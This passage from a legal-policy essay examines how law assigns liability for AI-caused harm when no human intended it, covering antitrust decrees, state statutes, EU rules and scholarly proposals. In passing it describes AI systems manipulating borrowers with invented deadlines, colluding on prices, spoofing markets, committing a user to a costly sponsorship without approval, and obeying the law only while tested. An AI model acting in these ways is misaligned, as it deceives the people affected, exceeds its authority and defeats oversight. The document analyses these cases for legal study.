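The Institute's best objection is that competitors do not need to share data to follow the same pricing rule. In its example, RealPage recommends that every landlord in a market raise rents by 20%. Each landlord guesses that the others have received similar advice and raises rents by 10%. Rents rise across the market even though no landlord has accepted the recommendation. The decree does bar RealPage from using the same artificial demand or supply curve for competing owners' buildings in the same metropolitan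 area. But it contains no general ban on giving competitors similar advice, and such a ban would be hard to write without also forbidding sensible advice that happens to suit them all.

The Justice Department stood by the RealPage settlement after considering eight public comments, according to its *Response to Public Comments* (2026). It has since started to use the terms as a standard for other companies. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) with the property manager Willow Bridge, filed in July, allows the company to use any pricing software that complies with the RealPage decree. If Willow Bridge buys from another supplier, that supplier must certify that its product meets either the RealPage terms or a stricter set in Willow Bridge's own agreement. A software company that wants customers like Willow Bridge may therefore have to follow rules that no legislature passed and no court has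 tested at trial, even if it never broke the law.

### Forbidding a company to blame its AI

Two American states have tried to stop defendants from shifting blame to an AI system. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to civil lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

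California's AB 316 would have prevented Air Canada from arguing that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, if the chatbot had misled a passenger there after the law took effect. That argument failed in Canada without such a statute, so AB 316 is probably more useful against a developer who argues that its system learned something unforeseeable after sale and that this broke the chain of causation. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. A developer may therefore argue that the harm was unforeseeable, as long as it does not use the AI's autonomy as an excuse in itself. Courts may find it hard to separate the two arguments.

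Under AB 316, plaintiffs must still prove any mental state their claim requires. Suppose the customer who was promised ninety days to return her coat sues the shop for fraud in California. The shop cannot argue that the chatbot acted alone, but it can still argue that nobody at the shop knew the promise was false. The customer has to prove this knowledge, so without evidence of it she loses the fraud claim before the shop needs a defence. She would not have to prove it in a negligence claim.

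Utah passed a similar rule in 2024 for the consumer laws that its Division of Consumer Protection enforces. It is no defence that generative AI "made the violative statement", "undertook the violative act" or was used to further the violation. But Utah's main consumer protection statute also lists deceptive acts that are violations only if a business commits them "knowingly or intentionally". Where the state relies on that list, it still has to show that the business had that state of mind.

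Under the same Utah legislation, a person can be guilty of a criminal offence if he commits it with the aid of generative AI, or if he "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" the AI to commit it. This partly addresses Ashton's responsibility gap, because the statute is worded as if a program could commit a crime. However, it does not explain how a court should decide whether an AI has committed an offence that requires a guilty mind, or whether someone who accidentally causes it to do so can be guilty. A court would probably be reluctant to read "otherwise causes" as creating strict liability for serious crimes.

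### Objective or effect

The EU's AI Act goes further in judging a system by its results. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

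The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator does not have to prove that a company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act's introductory recitals add that the company need not have intended the harm. Suppose a lender's chatbot earns a reward for each loan it sells, and learns that borrowers sign more quickly if it invents a deadline and tells them their family will suffer if they wait. If borrowers end up with ruinous debts, the lender could have broken Article 5 even though nobody there suggested or intended these tactics.

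The word "purposefully" complicates this reading, since it suggests that someone must have chosen a manipulative technique. If only a person can make that choice, the lender has a defence, and the words about effect apply only to the consequences of techniques that people chose. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission takes a broader view and accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training without anyone intending it. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the broader reading suits a law about AI better, because the narrower one would exempt the systems that their makers understand least.

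Article 5 would not help the customer with the coat. The chatbot made a mistake about a return policy, and a single mistake is hardly a manipulative technique, even if losing the price of a coat counted as significant harm. Intent can still affect the penalty, because authorities must consider whether a violation was intentional or negligent when they set a fine. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

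### Injury without fault

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed two directives on compensation for harm. The EU adopted the one on defective products, and the Commission withdrew the one written specifically for AI.

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

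The directive also helps people who cannot explain what went wrong inside a program. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. The presumptions would help the parents in the Law Commission's example of a household robot that injures a baby. The robot's makers could not escape liability just by showing that they took reasonable care, as they could in a negligence claim, but they could still argue that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover.

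The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial losses. Its strict liability therefore does not cover most of the harms that pricing programs, trading programs and chatbots cause, such as when a tenant pays too much rent, a trader loses money on a distorted benchmark or a customer loses money by relying on a chatbot's false promise.

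The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have covered more kinds of loss, but it would not have imposed strict liability. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant was at fault, for example by breaking a rule meant to prevent the damage, the court could have presumed that this fault caused the AI's harmful output. The defendant could then have tried to rebut the presumption. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. As a result, EU claims for financial loss from AI still depend mostly on each country's own law.

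## What have scholars proposed in place of intent?

Most statutes enacted so far cover one market or rule out one excuse. Legal scholars and economists have proposed more general replacements for intent. Most agree that a firm should not owe less care because it gave a job to a program instead of a person, but they disagree about what a plaintiff or prosecutor should have to prove.

### Reasonable care and presumed intent

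Ayres and Balkin propose two replacements for intent. First, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would hold the people behind it responsible for them. Second, where a human wrongdoer would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use a program would be liable for failing to take reasonable care. Using a program would not lower the standard where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of a trustee.

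Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law requires a guilty mind. In *Counterman*, the US Supreme Court required one to protect people who might otherwise be afraid to speak. A program is not afraid of anything, so Ayres and Balkin see no liberty to protect. They accept that people may have a right to hear what programs produce, but point out that a public figure can sue over a knowing lie even if readers wanted to read it.

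Some scholars would treat a chatbot that falsely accuses people of crimes as a defectively designed product rather than as a careless journalist. A court would ask whether the developer chose its training material carefully, tested and filtered the chatbot's answers, and fixed problems. A warning would not excuse a bad design. Under this approach, Mark Walters would not have had to prove actual malice by OpenAI, but he would still have needed evidence of what a careful developer would have done, which he lacked.

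Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced a bill with a similar rule in December 2023. It would have made people liable for certain securities law violations without proof of scienter, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violations. Congress did not pass it. Under such a rule, the fund whose program pushed up the benchmark would have to show what it had done to prevent manipulation.

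The weakness in the argument about liberty is that the defendant is always a person or a company. Fear of liability can silence a newspaper that drafts articles with a language model as easily as one that doesn't.

Presumed intent also works badly for acts that are wrongful only because of the intent behind them. Large orders foreseeably raise prices, and high-frequency traders foreseeably cancel most of their orders, so the presumption would treat many honest investors as manipulators and many honest traders as spoofers. It would not establish the missing agreement between the two hotels either.

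### A sliding scale

Ayres and Balkin would apply the same approach to every program. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), Bathaee would instead vary the required proof according to how closely people supervised the program and how well they could understand its decisions.

| | People can see how it decides | Nobody can see how it decides |
|---|---|---|
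| Closely supervised | The ordinary rules on intent apply. | Relying on it blindly can be evidence of intent. |
| Largely autonomous | The builder or user is liable for negligence in choosing, testing or monitoring it. | The builder or user bears the risk of its opacity. |

The fund's program belongs in the bottom right corner. If the head of trading approved its trades each day without understanding them, the program would move to the top right, and his blind reliance could help prove scienter. Bathaee suggests that a trader who sees his program frequently placing and cancelling orders, and does nothing to monitor or limit it, might be wilfully blind to spoofing. Frequent cancellation alone seems too common among honest traders to suggest wilful blindness.

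Bathaee would also shift the burden of proof where the law examines the reasons for a decision. A firm that let an opaque program act alone would have to show that the program's actions were justified.

He opposes strict liability as a general rule, arguing that it works only if developers can predict harm well enough to prevent it or insure against it, and that the risk of ruinous claims would keep small companies out of the market. But he makes an exception for programs that act alone in dangerous settings, including highly interconnected markets, and accepts that the exception would work like strict liability. The fund could therefore be strictly liable under his proposal.

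A firm might also try to choose its own category in the table by paying an employee to click "approve" on every trade and calling the program supervised. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) avoids such categories by asking whether each person behaved responsibly given what they knew about the system's tendencies. This test is fairer to people who had no warning, but it gives the fund less reason to find out how its program makes money.

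### Is negligence enough?

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) disputes Bathaee's premise that AI is too unpredictable for the existing rules. He argues that the type of output from current systems is generally foreseeable, even if the exact output is not. A shop, for example, knows that its chatbot will get some questions wrong, though not which ones.

Herbosch compares liability rules by the incentives they create. Suppose the shop's chatbot answers a million questions a year and, after every reasonable check, still gives 100 wrong answers that cost customers $50 each. Customers bear the $5,000 loss if the shop is liable only for negligence, while strict liability shifts it to the shop. Either rule encourages the shop to make checks that cost less than the harm they prevent. Strict liability also gives the shop a reason to use the chatbot less if the remaining errors cost more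 than the chatbot is worth.

Herbosch nevertheless concludes that deployers should not face strict liability, because their ability to prevent harm depends on what the developer tells them. The duty of care would instead rise with the deployer's knowledge, so a doctor who knows that a scan-reading program often misses small tumours should check its results more carefully than one who was told nothing. Herbosch also worries about discouraging useful systems that benefit people other than their users, as safer cars protect cyclists, and suggests that insurance or public subsidies could cover some of the harm.

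He would be much stricter with developers. He thinks strict liability is probably the best rule for highly complex systems such as self-driving cars, since users cannot judge the risks well. He is not entirely consistent about deployers. He first says strict liability is necessary for both developers and deployers when the victim never chose to deal with the AI, but then rejects it for deployers as too inflexible.

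Negligence has a more practical limit in pricing and trading. Herbosch notes that courts sometimes restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, the only kind suffered by the hotels' guests and the traders hurt by the benchmark. The hotels are also hard to call careless, since their programs did what the owners asked. The customer with the coat has a stronger claim, because the law on negligent misrepresentation covers financial losses from relying on a careless statement.

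### The cost of judging by patterns

The legal scholar Alessio Azzutti and others have suggested defining market manipulation by the harm it does or by the pattern of trades, instead of changing the required state of mind. A regulator could then prove its case from trading records, without emails or a cooperating programmer. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation already takes this approach in part.

Suppose an exchange's software examines 1,000,000 order patterns, of which 0.1% are manipulative. It catches 95% of the manipulative ones and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones.

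| | Manipulative | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one in 22 flagged patterns is manipulative, despite the test's apparent accuracy, because honest patterns are so much more common. If the exchange ran a second, equally accurate test on the flagged patterns, and the two tests' errors were unrelated, about 900 manipulative patterns and 400 honest ones would remain. In practice the errors would probably be related. If the first test flags an honest trader's quick cancellations as spoofing, the second may well flag them too.

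These numbers are tolerable if investigators use the test only to decide where to look. They can then read the firm's messages and code, as prosecutors did with Michael Coscia. If the pattern itself were the offence, all 19,980 honest patterns would be violations, regardless of any evidence of an honest purpose.

A definition based on harm would exclude trading patterns that never moved a price. But honest large orders move prices too, so the law would need an exception for legitimate reasons, like the European one, and a trader's reasons would matter again.

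### Auditing a seller's prices

Economists have a more precise test for pricing programs. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites the economist Joseph Harrington's argument that the law should look for the strategies that sustain collusion, not just for high prices. But a program's behaviour can mislead a regulator about its strategy, as the apparent retaliation in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiment showed.

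Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing the data that a seller's program collects in normal use. The audit measures "calibrated regret", which is roughly how much more the seller could have earned by changing its prices while everything else in the market stayed the same:

calibrated regret = for each price charged, the largest gain from replacing it with one other price every time, added together

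Suppose one of the two hotels charges $200 on 60 weeknights and $150 on 40 weekend nights. On a weeknight, it sells 50 rooms at $200, but would sell 65 at $180 or 66 at $150. On a weekend night, it sells 80 rooms at $150, but would sell 50 at $180 or 40 at $200. For simplicity, assume an occupied room costs the hotel nothing extra.

| Prices | Weeknights | Weekend nights | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
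| $200 on weeknights, $150 at weekends (actual) | $600,000 | $480,000 | $1,080,000 |
| $150 every night | $594,000 | $480,000 | $1,074,000 |
| $180 every night | $702,000 | $360,000 | $1,062,000 |
| $200 every night | $600,000 | $320,000 | $920,000 |
| $180 on weeknights, $150 at weekends | $702,000 | $480,000 | $1,182,000 |

The hotel's calibrated regret is $102,000, because it could have earned that much more by charging $180 whenever it charged $200. A competing hotel would have lowered its rate, but a colluding one might have kept it at $200 to avoid starting a price war.

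A weaker measure compares the hotel's revenue only with what it would have earned from one fixed price. The hotel would pass, because no single price would have earned more than its actual prices did. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that sellers can pass this weaker measure while charging high prices, even when neither has private information about demand. One seller can manipulate a rival's learning program into charging more, and both still pass.

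The audit examines each seller separately, so nobody has to prove an agreement. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls the underlying standard a "unilateral definition of competitive behavior". The standard is based on what the program did over a period, and applying it doesn't require access to the program's code.

An auditor also needs to know what would have happened at prices the seller did not charge. The 2024 version required a program to give every possible price some chance of being used, a requirement that a shop that always charges $2.99 and never $3.00 would not meet. The 2025 version drops this requirement. The auditor instead makes the assumption about unused prices that is least favourable to the seller but still fits the data, and the seller passes if its regret is low even then.

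A seller can fail the audit through incompetence, since a hotel that misjudges demand also forgoes profit. Hartline and colleagues reply that sellers can get programs that pass, so requiring every seller to pass would not harm the market. They suggest a per se rule, under which failing the audit is itself the violation. That would simplify enforcement, but it would also make some incompetent pricing illegal.

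A seller can also pass the audit when it shouldn't. An auditor who looked only at the weeknights and thought each occupied room cost the hotel $120 would calculate a profit of $4,000 a night at $200 and $3,900 at $180, so the higher price would look sensible. Hartline and colleagues found in simulations that Q-learning programs charging high prices could pass if the auditor allowed for costs far above their real costs. They suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market, but that would bring back some of the expense a per se rule is meant to avoid.

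*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic difficulty. In the market it analyses, one seller adopts a standard learning program, and a second seller then chooses its prices to earn as much as it can against that program. Prices approach the monopoly level even if the second seller's prices do not respond to the first seller's and so cannot contain a threat. An audit might still catch the second seller if a lower price would have earned it more against the prices the first seller actually charged. But the second seller could truthfully say that it was only trying to maximise its own revenue.

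### Programs that must obey the law

The proposals so far mostly deal with a program after it has done harm. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) would require developers to build AI agents that refuse to break the law, even when their owners tell them to break it. They would apply this duty in high-stakes settings, above all government, where legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits. They would have it supplement liability for developers and users.

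The agents would have legal duties without necessarily having any rights. The law already accepts the reverse for young children, who have rights but few duties. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) point out that human agents face financial and even criminal penalties for misbehaving, while software agents do not. This makes it more important to build obedience into the software.

An agent can obey a law about intent only if someone can define intent for it. Ayres and Balkin think programs have no intentions. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to pursue some result, and that a program can have one. Courts could treat an agent as knowing whatever was in its input, and infer its aims from its instructions, written reasoning and behaviour.

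As a fallback, the law could ignore the agent's state of mind. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a law against making false statements to obtain property. An agent would follow it by never making a false statement when trying to obtain someone's property, whatever it knew or intended. They suggest marking the agent's version of the offence with an asterisk, as in "deceptive business practice*", to distinguish it from the human one. An agent might commit the asterisked offence if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

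This would work well for the coat, because a shop can require its chatbot to check the return policy before answering. It would work badly for spoofing, because the orders are lawful without the intent to cancel them. The hotels' programs could comply fully with the Sherman Act and still keep prices high. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes the broader point that actions that are harmless when people take them may be harmful when AI systems take them at much greater speed or scale.

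*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) raises the concern that developers might reward agents for simulating lawful behaviour. An agent that obeyed the law only during tests would look the same as an obedient one until someone deployed it. Claude Opus 5's conduct in the vending machine games showed that knowing the law is not enough to make an agent follow it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still cautiously call law-following AI a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

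### Who chose the harmful step?

In March 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He could not afford it and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

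In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) uses this case to argue that courts should divide liability according to how the user and the agent interacted. A court would examine the log of instructions, messages and actions to determine whether a person had set a goal, whether the harmful step was a means to that goal, whether the agent had permission to take it, and whether the agent should have asked for confirmation first.

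Heyneman set the goal and the agent chose the means. Yao compares him to a client who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Since nobody can sue the agent, liability would move to the company that built or deployed it without a spending limit or a requirement to ask for approval. If an agent abandons the user's goal, Yao would make the developer strictly liable, comparing the agent to an employee who leaves work to do something of his own. If a person follows an agent's advice, liability would depend on whether the system had shown its sources and its uncertainty, and whether the person had ignored them.

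Yao would also require developers to make agents confirm risky actions, show how uncertain they are, check that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. A court can check for these features without deciding the agent's intent.

Yao acknowledges that the company most likely to be sued often controls the log, and suggests that courts count a missing or incomplete log against the company. The comparison with contractors creates another problem because it rewards vague instructions. A hotel owner who tells a program only to "maximise profit" leaves it to choose the means, so she has a better defence than one who gives it careful instructions.

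The fund could not shift liability in this way, because it built its own program. But a trading program would be useless if it needed approval for every trade that might affect other people. The fund could require approval for each new strategy, but if the program learned gradually, it would be hard to tell when a strategy became new. The same problem arises under the European testing rules.

### The three cases compared

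The table shows how the proposals would apply to the two hotels, the fund and the shop's chatbot if nobody at any of the firms knew what the programs were doing.

| Proposal | Hotels with high prices | Fund that moved the benchmark | Shop that promised ninety days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin: reasonable care or presumed intent | Probably nobody pays, because presumed intent is not an agreement. | The fund pays if the higher benchmark was foreseeable or it took too little care. | The shop or developer pays if it designed, tested or used the chatbot carelessly. |
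| Bathaee: sliding scale | Probably nobody pays without proof of an agreement. | The fund pays if it was unreasonable to let an opaque program trade alone, and possibly without proof of fault. | The shop pays if it was unreasonable to let the chatbot answer alone. |
| Herbosch: negligence for deployers | Nobody pays, because the hotels were not careless. | The fund pays for carelessness, if the court allows claims for purely financial loss. | The shop pays for carelessness. |
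| Harm or pattern tests | Each hotel that fails the audit pays. Nobody has to prove an agreement. | The fund pays on proof that its trades distorted the benchmark. | These tests do not cover the chatbot's statement. |
| O'Keefe and colleagues: law-following design | Nobody pays, because matching prices is lawful. | The fund pays if it had a duty to build a program that avoids manipulation and did not. | The shop or developer pays if it had a duty to prevent false sales promises and did not. |
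| Yao: interaction | Nobody pays, because high prices alone are not a civil wrong. | The fund pays if it let the program take risky steps without safeguards. | The shop or developer pays if the chatbot hid its sources or its uncertainty. |

Of these proposals, only the audit would apply to the hotels, because it alone changes what counts as collusion. The others change what a court must find out about the people behind a program. That helps little when those people were allowed to do what the program did.

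### Can criminal punishment do without a guilty mind?

Most of these proposals concern compensation or regulation. Ayres and Balkin go further, at least in principle. They mention criminal law as an area where intent rules cause difficulty. Where a human would need to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they would apply only a standard of reasonableness. Applied literally, this could make a trader guilty of spoofing for failing to test his program properly. Spoofing carries up to ten years in prison in the United States.

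Criminal law already punishes some people who had no guilty mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in the company's Baltimore warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning to others, but prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to do so.

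The Court has been much less willing to do this for more serious crimes. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man took old bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them as scrap. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The statute did not clearly require intent, but the Court refused to treat a crime so close to theft like a breach of food safety rules, and it reversed his conviction.

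In *Gypsum*, the 1978 case on criminal price fixing, the Court required intent partly because lawful and unlawful business conduct can look alike. It feared that managers would avoid useful, lawful conduct if an honest misjudgement could make them criminals. The same concern applies to trading, where even a good pattern test can flag many more honest traders than manipulators. The concern remains even if, as Ayres and Balkin argue, programs have no liberty to protect, because a human would still be the one sent to prison.

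O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a separate criminal code for AI agents, with offences that leave out the mental element or replace it with an objective test. Developers could learn from such a code what their agents must never do. But an agent's breach would not show that anyone at the firm deserved punishment. Gervais and Nay would instead ask whether the people who deployed the agent were reckless.

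Legislatures could also make it a crime to deploy a dangerous program without testing it, or to leave it running after a warning. The fund's head of trading would then be guilty for what he did after reading the compliance report, even though he had not planned the trades. The offence would not cover a firm that tested its program carefully and still missed the problem.

A fine on the company is easier to justify without a guilty mind, because nobody goes to prison. But European regulators can already fine companies for manipulation without a criminal case. A conviction mainly adds the public judgment that the firm deserves blame, which is hard to defend if nobody there did anything blameworthy.
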